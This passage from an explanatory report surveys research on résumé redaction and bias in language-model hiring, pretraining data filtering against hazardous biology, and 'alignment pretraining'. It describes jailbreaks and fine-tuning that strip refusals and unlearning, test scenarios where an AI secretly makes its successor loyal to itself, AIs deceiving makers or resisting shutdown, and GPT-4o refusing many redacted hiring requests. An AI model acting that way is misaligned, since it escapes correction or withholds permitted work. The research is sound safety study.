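If refusing to share data does not keep a fact private, the law could regulate what companies infer and how they use those inferences. Barocas and Nissenbaum favor asking whether a use of information fits the norms of the setting it came from. This approach is called contextual integrity, and researchers now also apply it to AI agents. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) propose requiring companies to justify high-risk inferences in advance. A company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and how accurate it is.

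Such rules would protect Ben whatever Anna does. An employer barred from considering pregnancy would break the rule by inferring it from shopping data, even if every customer behind the pattern had agreed to share their data. The EU has taken some steps in this direction by banning the inference of race or religion from biometric data.

Limits on inference are harder to enforce than limits on collection, though. An auditor can check whether a hospital's records are in a training set. But a hiring model can mark down applicants who are likely to be pregnant without producing the prediction "pregnant," and the x-ray studies show that it is hard to tell whether a network uses a trait that its inputs reveal, so a regulator would often have to test outcomes instead.

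Rules about use also work only on people who can be held to them. They will not stop a stalker who runs a downloaded model on someone's old posts. A company that already holds the data can also use it differently if the law changes or the company gets a new owner. Preventing the company from getting the data in the first place avoids that risk.

Limits on collection therefore remain useful, especially for facts that other people's data predict poorly. If the correlation between the siblings' risks were 0.2 instead of 0.8, Anna's data would remove only 4 percent of the uncertainty about Ben's, so his refusal would protect nearly all of his privacy.

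## Does redacting identity make a language model treat people equally?

Employers who screen résumés with a language model often redact names, contact details and other identifying facts first. This is harder than deleting the sex column from a bank's table, because a résumé is free text, and anything in it, from a hobby to a choice of words, may point to the applicant's sex or ethnicity.

A language model also brings associations from its training text, which includes a great deal about who plays netball. It can therefore connect that hobby with a group on the first résumé it receives, even if the employer has never discriminated. A credit model, by contrast, learns to use postcodes as a proxy only if they help predict the outcomes in the bank's records. But people can also give a language model instructions, so an employer could leave the name in and tell the model to ignore it.

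Employers may also want to keep some facts that hint at identity. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) audited a tool on a Dutch job site for academics that suggests the order in which a hiring committee should read CVs. Before scoring a CV, the tool removes names, contact details, birth dates and national identification numbers. It keeps university names because they help show whether an applicant suits the job.

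### What languages and hobbies reveal

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested how much identity remains in a résumé without a name. They had an AI model write one neutral résumé for each of 100 job descriptions from Singapore. They then made 40 versions of each, 4,000 in all, by keeping the qualifications the same and adding a short section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Each version suggested a man or a woman from one of four groups: Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian. One Malay man, for example, spoke Malay, practiced the martial art silat, helped with crowd control at a mosque and worked out at a gym.

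The researchers asked models to guess each applicant's ethnicity and gender, and measured the guesses by F1. For Malay applicants, precision is the share of the model's "Malay" guesses that are right, and recall is the share of the Malay résumés that it identifies. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A perfect model scores 1, and a model with 90 percent precision and 60 percent recall scores 0.72. The models' average scores across the groups ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. Thirty-two professionals in Singapore did about as well, so a human recruiter would notice these cues too.

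For one model, Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers removed hobbies, then volunteering, then activities and finally languages. The model's score for guessing ethnicity was 0.972 with every cue present and stayed about as high until languages were removed, when it fell to 0.130, close to the 0.1 it would get by always guessing the same group. Languages alone were therefore enough to reveal ethnicity, but because they were the last cue left, the experiment doesn't rule out that the other cues reveal it too.

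Information about gender was spread more widely across the cues. The score was 0.474 with languages alone, 0.774 with activities added, 0.861 with volunteering as well, and 0.980 with all four kinds of cue. Each addition raised the score, much as combining weak proxies does in a table of features.

The cues also affected hiring choices. All 18 models compared each version with the neutral résumé, which had no personal section, and picked the better candidate or declared a tie. Every ethnic group did better than even on average, perhaps because the models favored a fuller résumé. But the win rates of the best and worst of the eight groups differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points. The models also scored each résumé from 1 to 100, and the share of jobs in which a group reached the top score differed by 6.3 percentage points. Chinese men most often ranked first, while Indian and Malay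 applicants tended to rank last. Small differences in scores could produce the gap in top scores, since one point can decide who comes first.

Some of these cues may be relevant to the job, since a manager could reasonably prefer someone from a robotics club for an engineering post. Tan and colleagues therefore ran another test on four models, varying only the list of languages. The Chinese version still won most often in all four, and the gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 0.8 to 13.3 points. None of the job descriptions required a particular language, but an employer in Singapore might value Mandarin anyway, so the test does not completely separate ethnicity from usefulness.

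The cues were also deliberate stereotypes. Few real applicants list a language, a sport, a charity and a hobby that all point to the same group. The results show how models respond to strong cues. Tan and colleagues warn against reading these results as rates of discrimination in actual hiring.

### Redacting the languages too

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested whether removing the list of languages as well as the name would hide an applicant's background from a language model. They wrote 620 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney, all of which listed English as the only language. The applicants' interests and community work suggested one of five backgrounds: Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese. Nine models identified the intended background 75.7 percent of the time. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but with the faintest cues their accuracy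 ranged from 8.6 to 69.0 percent.

Yet the background hardly affected the models' scores. Any effect common to the minority groups was smaller than 0.13 points out of 100. The models' shortlisting decisions were less informative, because every applicant met all the mandatory requirements and most models shortlisted everyone. As with race in x-rays, a model's ability to recover an attribute does not show that its decisions depend on it.

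Chen and Xiao also found that a test's design can create an apparent bias. When they made models choose between two résumés, minority applicants seemed to be only 39 percent as successful as Anglo ones. The models were mostly picking whichever résumé came first, and the gap disappeared when they could declare a tie. This doesn't explain the gaps in Singapore, where the researchers allowed ties and presented every pair in both orders.

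Redaction can also fail if an AI model saw the person's name while helping to write the résumé. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, gave models 30 real job seekers' profiles, each paired with 40 different names, and had them write résumés in German. The researchers then deleted the names and merged male and female job titles, such as *Kaufmann* and *Kauffrau* (salesman and saleswoman). A simple classifier based on word counts still correctly identified the deleted name as male or female in 82.5 percent of GPT-4o mini's résumés and 87.7 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's.

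The classifier's best clue to gender was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a skilled worker, which the models used more often for women. So the name had influenced the wording before anyone removed it. Applicants can avoid this by leaving their names out of the prompt. The same classifier could barely distinguish text written for people with German names from text written for people with Turkish names, so the wording revealed much less about ethnicity than about gender.

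### Removing a name or telling the model to ignore it

If the name is the only cue to identity, redacting it works much better than telling the model to ignore it. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, converted 60 American résumés to the standard Japanese format and presented each under 12 male and 12 female names. Five models rated the candidates from 1 to 10, and gave those with female names 0.162 points more on average. Telling the models to disregard names and gender completely did not significantly change the gap, which was still 0.137 points.

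The researchers then used a privacy filter to replace each name with a placeholder. They left GPT-4o out of the comparison because it refused 42 percent of these requests. For the other models, the filter reduced a 0.139-point gap by 0.135 points.

The design guaranteed this success, because the male and female versions differed only in the name and became identical once the filter removed it. A real Japanese résumé normally includes a photograph, which an employer would also have to remove. The failure of the instruction is more informative, because nothing in the design prevented the instruction from working.

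The two ratings differed in 17 percent of the filtered pairs, even though the résumés in each pair were identical. The typical random difference was about 0.57 points, several times the average effect of gender. Redaction removed a small, systematic advantage for women, but each applicant's rating still depended a good deal on chance.

Redaction therefore works better when identity is revealed in one place than in several. Only the name revealed it in the Japanese experiment, but in Singapore several lines did, and an employer who deleted them all would also delete volunteering and activities that applicants may want considered.

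Partial redaction could make treatment less equal. Female names raised ratings in the Japanese study, but in the Singapore scoring test, the versions with women's activities and hobbies ranked below the men's in all four ethnic groups. If a model responded to real résumés in both ways, removing only the names would take away the cue that helps women and leave the ones that hurt them. Neither study tested both kinds of cue on the same résumés, so this is only a possibility.

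### Why an instruction is a poor substitute

An instruction can narrow the gap between groups without making a model's answers resemble those it would give without the information. Christian and Mazor (2026) tested this in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, using 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or promote someone. For each decision, they compared a model's answers with and without the person's race and gender in the prompt.

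The table gives the average distance from the model's own blind answer, measured in log-odds of answering "yes." A shift of 1.34 would turn a 50 percent chance of "yes" into 79 percent.

| Prompt containing race and gender | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No further instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Told not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Told to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Told to answer as if it did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
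| Given a redacted version as well | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions partly reduced the models' preferences for particular groups, but every instruction moved the answers further from the blind answers. Some made a model more likely to say "yes" to everybody. Adding a redacted version and telling the model to consider only that version did not restore the blind answer, because the original was still in the context. The distance from the blind answers can overstate the practical effect, since a large shift in log-odds may not change the decision of a model that was already almost certain.

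Christian and Mazor propose letting the model send a redacted prompt to a fresh copy of itself. If the copy never receives the person's race or gender, they cannot affect its answer. But GPT-4.1, when given the choice, used the copy in only 24 percent of cases when told to ignore race and gender, and in 35 percent when told to answer as if it did not know them. Some of its redacted prompts still contained "he" or "she." An employer would do better to redact every résumé before giving it to the model.

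### Realistic prompts and internal edits

Instructions can look more effective than they are because researchers often test them with simple prompts. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models plain hiring tasks with a warning against bias and found almost no racial or gender gaps. When they added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates appeared despite the same warnings. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap in favor of Black applicants grew from 2 points to 11.

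The details interacted in hard-to-predict ways. When given a description of Meta's culture and limited to yes-or-no answers, three leading commercial models favored Black applicants by 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning first, but returned when they were also instructed to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Wherever gaps appeared, they favored Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Removing Meta's language about diversity made little difference.

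Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed the problem. The researchers examined 63 résumés for which changing the demographic cue reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Removing names would not have been enough either. When Karvonen and Marks added an alumni group to anonymous résumés, models favored applicants from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. A college is the kind of fact the Dutch tool keeps because it may be relevant to the job.

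Their alternative to redaction leaves the résumé alone and edits the model's internal activity, using a method related to linear concept erasure. They average the activity produced by texts about Black people and by texts about white people, and use the difference to find a direction that represents race. If u is that direction, scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups along it, the edit changes the activity v to

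v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

If the groups average 4 and 2 along this direction, for example, the edit sets everyone to 3. It leaves the rest of the activity unchanged. The researchers apply the edit at every layer and to every token, and they use a second direction for gender.

In the four open models they tested, this kept the gaps below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. It also worked for the colleges, although the directions came from texts that used other cues. This suggests that the models were responding to race and not just to the colleges' prestige. The intervention also lowered MMLU scores by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

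The edit can catch cues spread across a résumé without anyone having to find and delete them. But an employer needs access to the model's internal activity to use it, and companies generally don't provide that for closed models. The method also assumes that the model represents race and gender mostly along a single direction each. The experiments compared only Black with white applicants and men with women.

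### Changing the model instead of the résumé

Bias can also change when the résumés stay the same. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models the same 24,024 pairs of applicants for real US jobs. The applicants in each pair differed only in having a typically Black or typically white name. The researchers compared men and women in a similar way for 13 of the models. The table shows some of the results, in percentage points. A positive number means the model invited more white or male applicants to the next stage.

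| Model | Released | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 2026 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Among OpenAI's models, both gaps reversed and then vanished. The applicants and the prompt stayed the same, so the change must have come from the models. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' training after pretraining first overcorrected the bias in the pretraining text and then became more precise. That would fit the OpenAI results, but the researchers did not test it, and the models differ in other ways. The study also included only one model from 2023, and several 2026 models from other companies still favor Black applicants.

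A model that shows almost no gap in one test may still show one in another. The audit used a single short prompt, without the descriptions of company culture that brought bias back in Karvonen and Marks's experiments. The result can also depend on what the model is asked to decide. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found that older models were more likely to hire women but mostly offered them less pay.

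A model can also treat two races equally on average while treating individuals unequally. GPT-5.4 mini gave the two applicants different answers in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4 percent, compared with 5.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The newer model favored the Black applicant in about half of those 1,775 pairs and the white applicant in the rest, so the differences canceled out. Some of these differences may have been random, like the differing ratings of identical résumés in Japan. But an applicant who loses an interview because of a name is not helped when someone of another race loses one for the same reason. Without names, the two applications would have been identical, and any difference in the answers would have been random.

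## Can filtering training data keep a language model ignorant of dangerous subjects?

Redacting a résumé keeps a fact from a language model for one decision, but the model still has everything it learned in training. Pretraining data filtering removes material before the model is trained on it, and no prompt can make a model recall something it never learned. Researchers have studied filtering mainly for subjects such as the biology of dangerous pathogens, where developers want a model that can't help with a weapon however someone asks.

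### Refusal, unlearning and ignorance

The usual safeguard is refusal training, in which a developer trains a finished model to decline dangerous requests. The knowledge stays in the model, so a user can still extract it with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the refusals. A company that runs its own model can also screen questions and answers. But anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without screening, or fine-tune it (train it further) until it stops refusing.

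Machine unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a trained model. In one method, circuit breaking, developers train the model so that text on the forbidden subject scrambles its internal activity while other text has its normal effect. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues report in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (updates to the model's parameters), or fewer, can consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind. The protection wore off quickly even when they trained circuit-broken models on ordinary Wikipedia text rather than text on the forbidden subject, which suggests that the method had hidden the knowledge more than removed it.

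### The *Deep Ignorance* filter

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering lasts longer. In place of truly dangerous information, they used biology related to bioweapons but harmless enough to publish in a test. They took 24,453 scientific papers of this kind from an existing research collection, along with ordinary biology papers for comparison.

The filter's first stage is a keyword search, which takes little compute. A language model went through the papers and picked out 6,178 technical terms that seldom appear in general text. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data without further checks, as about 92 percent of the web documents did.

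The second stage is a classifier, a small language model that the researchers trained on about 198,000 labeled documents. It reads each flagged document in pieces and estimates how likely each piece is to contain the unwanted biology. If any piece scores above a threshold, the whole document is removed. The researchers set the threshold at only about 1 percent because they preferred losing harmless documents to keeping hazardous ones. Building and running both stages took less than 1 percent as much computing as training the model. The researchers also tried a cruder version that skips the classifier and removes every document the keywords flag, which was 8.4 percent of the web documents.

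They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens came from the web and the last 50 billion from a mixture with many more scientific papers. The table shows scores on questions about the unwanted biology and on four general tests. In the "options hidden" version, the model never sees the four possible answers together, and the researchers compare the probability it assigns to each. Guessing would score 25 percent in both versions.

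| Filter on web text | Filter on final mixture | Unwanted biology, options shown | Unwanted biology, options hidden | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden, but they kept half or slightly more of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing when the options were shown. Some of that remaining lead may come from skill at multiple-choice tests. The researchers had already dropped 405 questions that three other models answered correctly without seeing the question, but the remaining items may still contain subtler clues. Filtering hardly changed general performance, and the apparent gains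 come mostly from one test of predicting the last word of a passage.

The researchers trained the unfiltered model only until it scored 50 percent on the public version of the biology test, so the experiment can't show how much knowledge filtering would remove from a leading model.

They also added false biology to the training data, expecting this to make a model harder to retrain. This had no clear benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores.

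### How long the ignorance lasts

The filtered models resisted retraining on the missing biology for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not very much, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect getting good training data to be harder. The research collection and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous data would probably take more expertise to assemble. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone who already had suitable data could now undo the filter for less than $100.

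Maiwald and colleagues studied models that learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins instead of from text. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Filtering is the main safeguard for biological models like these, and the developers of two prominent ones, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left many viral sequences out of the training data. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins and hardly changed their performance on others, and the effect grew with the size of the model. But most of the loss was in one family, the retroviruses, on which the unfiltered models had performed best. Further training on the missing proteins restored almost all the lost performance, and the computing cost at most about $80.

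Filtering an open-weight model's training data mainly stops people who lack the data or skill to retrain the model. That may still be worth doing, because they far outnumber those who lack only a clever prompt. If a company keeps its model's parameters private, retraining is less of a risk, and filtering mainly guards against jailbreaks.

### Precision and recall

A filter loses recall when it keeps a hazardous document, and precision when it discards a harmless one.

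Suppose a corpus has 100,000 documents, of which 1,000 are hazardous. A keyword filter removes 8,000 documents, including 980 hazardous ones. Its recall is 980 / 1,000, or 98 percent, but its precision is only 980 / 8,000, or about 12 percent, because it also discards 7,020 harmless documents. A more selective classifier removes 900 documents, 800 of them hazardous. Its precision is 89 percent, but its recall is only 80 percent, so the model will learn from the 200 hazardous documents that remain.

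*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) uses the *Deep Ignorance* filter as an example of this problem, citing a precision of 44 percent at a recall of 98 percent and a loss of more than 8 percent of the training data. These figures describe the keyword list without the classifier. The 44 percent comes from a test set in which more than a third of the documents were hazardous. Many of the harmless ones were included because they had triggered the keyword list, which lowered the measured precision, but the list's precision was probably still much lower on the web, where hazardous documents are far rarer. When O'Brien and colleagues raised the classifier's threshold to 50 percent, the keyword list and classifier together removed only 0.94 percent of web documents. If that is close to the true share of hazardous documents, about one in nine of the documents that the keyword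 list removed was hazardous.

Discarding 8 percent of the documents did little harm to the general scores, but those tests contain little specialist biology, which the filter is most likely to remove by mistake. Documents the filter misses may matter more as models improve, because a model that learns faster needs fewer examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists it as an open question whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

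### Filtering single tokens

Much of the imprecision comes from removing whole documents. An article about growing vegetables in water may mention E. coli in one sentence, and the filter must either keep that sentence or remove the entire article. Models can learn a surprising amount from such fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

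In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered out only the words about the unwanted subject. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of neighboring subjects such as biology. A language model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it and adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. Loss masking lets the model read the medical tokens but ignores its errors in predicting them. Token removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it.

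Labeling the tokens by hand would take far too long, so Rathi and Radford first found about 600 internal features of an existing model that respond to medical content. They labeled the tokens that strongly activated at least two of these features, extended the labels to related neighboring words, and trained a small classifier to reproduce the labels with less compute.

They measured the result as a slowdown, C / C′, where C is the amount of computing used to train the filtered model and C′ is the amount an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal. Because errors fall slowly as computing grows, a large slowdown corresponds to a much smaller increase in error. If errors fell in proportion to C^(−0.05), for example, a slowdown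 of 7,000 would mean 56 percent more error, and a slowdown of 30 would mean 19 percent more.

The practical effect was still large. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on more distant subjects.

Token removal was also the hardest to undo by retraining. The largest model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to relearn medicine as a model that had gone through unlearning. One trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found. The two studies used different subjects, model sizes and unlearning methods, so the size of the advantage depends on the setting.

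Ignorance of a subject could make a model worse at recognizing the questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The token-removal model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused other questions barely more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

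Filtering depends on accurate labels. When researchers added random mistakes to the labels, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more tokens, though this reduces the model's performance on everything else.

### Confining a subject to part of the network

Shilov and colleagues let the model learn the dangerous subject, but reserve a small part of every layer for it that the developer can later delete. When the model trains on a document labeled as hazardous, only the reserved part changes. On some of the harmless documents, the model trains with the reserved part switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Documents with no clear label train the whole network. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

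This method tolerates labeling mistakes better than a filter does. Once the model relies mainly on the reserved part for a subject, that part also absorbs most of what the model learns from hazardous documents that nobody labeled. Shilov and colleagues showed this with a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 1 million tokens of it.

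They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and deleted the part meant to hold its knowledge of biology. They compared it with two filtered models, one trained without biology articles and the other also without articles on medicine, chemistry or the environment. At any given level of general performance, the model with the deleted part was worse at biology than both filtered models. It took 350 steps to relearn the subject, compared with 325 and 350 for the filtered models and 50 for a model that had been put through unlearning. The method needed 5 or 6 percent more computation to reach the same general performance. These models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers measured how well they predicted text about biology but didn't test whether they could do anything dangerous with it.

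A later version handles several subjects at once. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a removable module for each subject to every layer, whose output is then

y = E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + … + mₙEₙ(x).

E₁ is the shared part of the layer, and the other E's are the modules. Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The design resembles FlexOlmo, which gives each data owner a separate expert, except that the developer rather than a router decides which modules run. A hospital's virologists could use a model with the virology module on, while the public gets the same model with it off. Before releasing the parameters publicly, the developer would have to delete the module.

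Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Switching a module off had about the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data, and this held in models of up to 5 billion parameters. Filtering would have required five training runs to produce the same choice of models. The method also resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, but this test used only about half a million tokens, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*.

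### What a filtered model can still read

None of these methods stops a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of papers about the unwanted biology, and asked their models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they could read the abstract. A model with a search tool could find such a paper by itself.

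Circuit breaking has the opposite strengths. It is easy to undo by retraining, but until then it stops a model from using information about the forbidden subject, even when the prompt supplies it. Models with both safeguards did better across the attacks than models with either one alone, but no model withstood retraining combined with supplied text.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can give a model the right paper, or a search tool that finds it, could also read the paper without the model. This is a fair reply if the danger is a single fact, but it is weaker if the danger is a model that reads 50 papers and explains how they fit together to someone who couldn't have understood them. A filtered model's ability to use documents it is given can also be useful to a company that runs its own model, because the company could give trusted researchers a database on the filtered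 subject and withhold it from everyone else. Restricting the search tool is a separate safeguard.

### What a filtered model can work out

A model might also reconstruct the missing knowledge from permitted science. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) shows that this is possible in simple cases. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris without writing out any reasoning, although no training document said so.

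How much a model can learn about a filtered subject from the remaining data depends on the subject. In a test on children's stories, Roland and colleagues left out those about deadlines. The filtered model still handled such stories as well as an unfiltered model trained with 65 percent as much computing, presumably because it learned most of what it needed from other stories. In medicine, where token removal caused a 7,000-fold slowdown, the model seems to have learned very little from the remaining text. The protein models fell between these two cases. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the models trained without viral proteins improved at predicting the effects of viral mutations by about 36 percent as much as the unfiltered models did. That estimate is rough, with a margin of error from 13 to 60 percent, but it suggests that a model can learn something about viral proteins from other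 proteins.

Filtering should therefore work best for facts that nobody could predict, such as the results of particular experiments, and worst for skills that follow from general ability. A model that understands software well can look for security flaws by reading the code, even if it has never read about an attack. *Open Technical Problems* notes that offensive hacking and defensive security are closely intertwined, so removing one may damage the other.

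None of these experiments let a model reason at length, which the leading models now do, so they probably understate how much a capable model could reconstruct. Rathi and Radford suspect that sufficiently capable models could learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that get past a filter, or from a few examples in a prompt. But they expect filtering to remain useful even then. A model that works out a dangerous subject step by step writes down much more of its reasoning than one that remembers the answer, so a monitoring system has more to detect. This helps only if someone monitors the model, and a person running a downloaded copy can choose not to.

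### What developers say they filter

By 2025 Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content out of pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a model is ignorant of a subject or has only learned to refuse questions about it.

Reflection removed sexual content and sensitive personal data from the training text of Beam, its open-weight model from late 2026, and says that future models will have filters tailored to individual harms. For dangerous subjects, Beam relies mainly on refusal training, and it can still answer many questions about them. It scored 61 percent on questions about practical laboratory work with human pathogens, the highest of 13 open models, though four others were within about a point. All 13 scored above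 31 percent, which is better than the median expert's score on questions from the expert's own field.

Reflection rates Beam's biological risk as limited because the model adds little to what comparable open models already make possible. If that is right, filtering only Beam's training data would also have achieved little, since anyone it thwarted could download a comparable model instead. Filtering open models protects the public only if most leading developers do it, and each bears the cost of its own filter.

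The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists high costs, errors and damage to data quality among the difficulties of filtering training data. The *Deep Ignorance* filter needed little computing, so the main costs are probably expert labels and testing whether the filter works. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes experiments on pretraining data as expensive, error-prone and slow. To test a filter properly, a developer has to train at least one model from scratch.

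The same tools can also be used for censorship. *Position* (2026), a paper about dual uses of alignment research, warns that a keyword filter can easily remove a historical event from a model's training data, and that better language models make it easier to remove whole viewpoints. Anyone who filters or manipulates a public dataset can also affect other developers' models without those developers knowing. This is a reason for developers to publish what they filter, at least in outline, because outsiders otherwise can't tell whether a filter removes information about pathogens or political content.

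*International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviors. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because precise scientific facts appear in a small share of documents, so a filter can remove most of what teaches them. A model doesn't need such precise knowledge to write something insulting or go along with a harmful request, and it can learn those tendencies from text that no filter would flag.

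## Does filtering training data change how a language model behaves?

### Facts and examples

Developers can filter out pathogen protocols to keep those facts from a model. They can also filter out examples of bad behavior, such as insults or stories about AIs that deceive their makers, in the hope that the model won't learn to imitate them.

Developers can check whether filtering kept a model from learning a fact by asking it questions, but to check whether filtering kept it from learning a bad habit, they have to test how it behaves. Bad examples in the training data can also help a model avoid copying them. For instance, a model that has never read an insult may not recognize that it is about to write one.

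### Training on text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* tests whether models pick up bad behavior from text about AI. Much of that text describes AIs that deceive people or resist being shut down. If a model learns from this text what an "AI assistant" is like, it may behave that way when a developer gives it that role.

The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained the first on ordinary text. For the second, they used a list of forbidden terms to remove most discussion of AI, about 9 percent of the pretraining text, and replaced it by repeating some of the remaining text. For the other two, they added invented articles, textbook chapters and stories about AIs in high-stakes situations to the ordinary text. These documents made up about 1 percent of the total and showed AIs misbehaving for one model and behaving well for the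 other.

The test had 4,174 situations with two options each. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to its own. The invented documents covered 2,671 of these situations. The researchers held out the other 1,503 to check whether any effect carried over to them. They then gave every model the same post-training and tested it again, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. Its last row shows another model, which combined filtering with good examples.

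| Training text | Main questions | Held-out questions | Main questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Discussion of AI removed, well-behaved AIs added | 4% | 4% | 7% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more, and most of that advantage survived post-training.

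The baseline of 45 percent may reflect the lack of a consistent preference on many questions, rather than a preference for misbehaving. With two options, a model that guesses at random picks the misaligned one half the time. The model trained on ordinary text also had the strongest tendency to favor whichever option came first. Because the researchers presented each question in both orders, this tendency pulls its score toward 50 percent.

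A model can also get a low score without good examples. OLMo 2, a public model of similar size trained without these documents, chose the misaligned option 8 percent of the time after its own post-training. The study's post-training data mostly concerned misuse by people rather than deception by an AI, so more relevant data might have narrowed the gap.

Adding good examples throughout training lowered the average score on seven general tests from 49 to 45 percent, while filtering alone lowered it to 48. The largest losses were 11 points each, on easy science questions and on common sense about physical objects. The researchers trained each model only once, at a cost of about $35,000, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

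### Why addition beat removal

Removing discussion of AI leaves a model with almost no examples of what an AI does when it could gain by deceiving someone. The added documents supply such examples. Many describe an AI that considers the harmful option, rejects it, and explains why, so the model can learn both to recognize the temptation and to turn it down. The filter also removed favorable discussion of AI, so the experiment does not show what would happen if a developer removed only the bad examples.

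The added documents also closely matched the test, an advantage a developer might not have in practice. The researchers generated about 2,800 of them for each main question. The result on the held-out questions shows that the model did not just memorize answers, but both sets of questions came from the same field and the same question-writing model. Adding fiction about good AIs instead, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, worked much less well. Good examples may therefore need to resemble the situations in which the model could misbehave, which a developer would have to anticipate.

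### Toxic text that makes toxicity easier to suppress

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a case against filtering out bad examples in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with a billion parameters on clean web text and added varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction that represents toxicity. The table gives toxicity scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, from one of their two tests.

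| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | 10 percent from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
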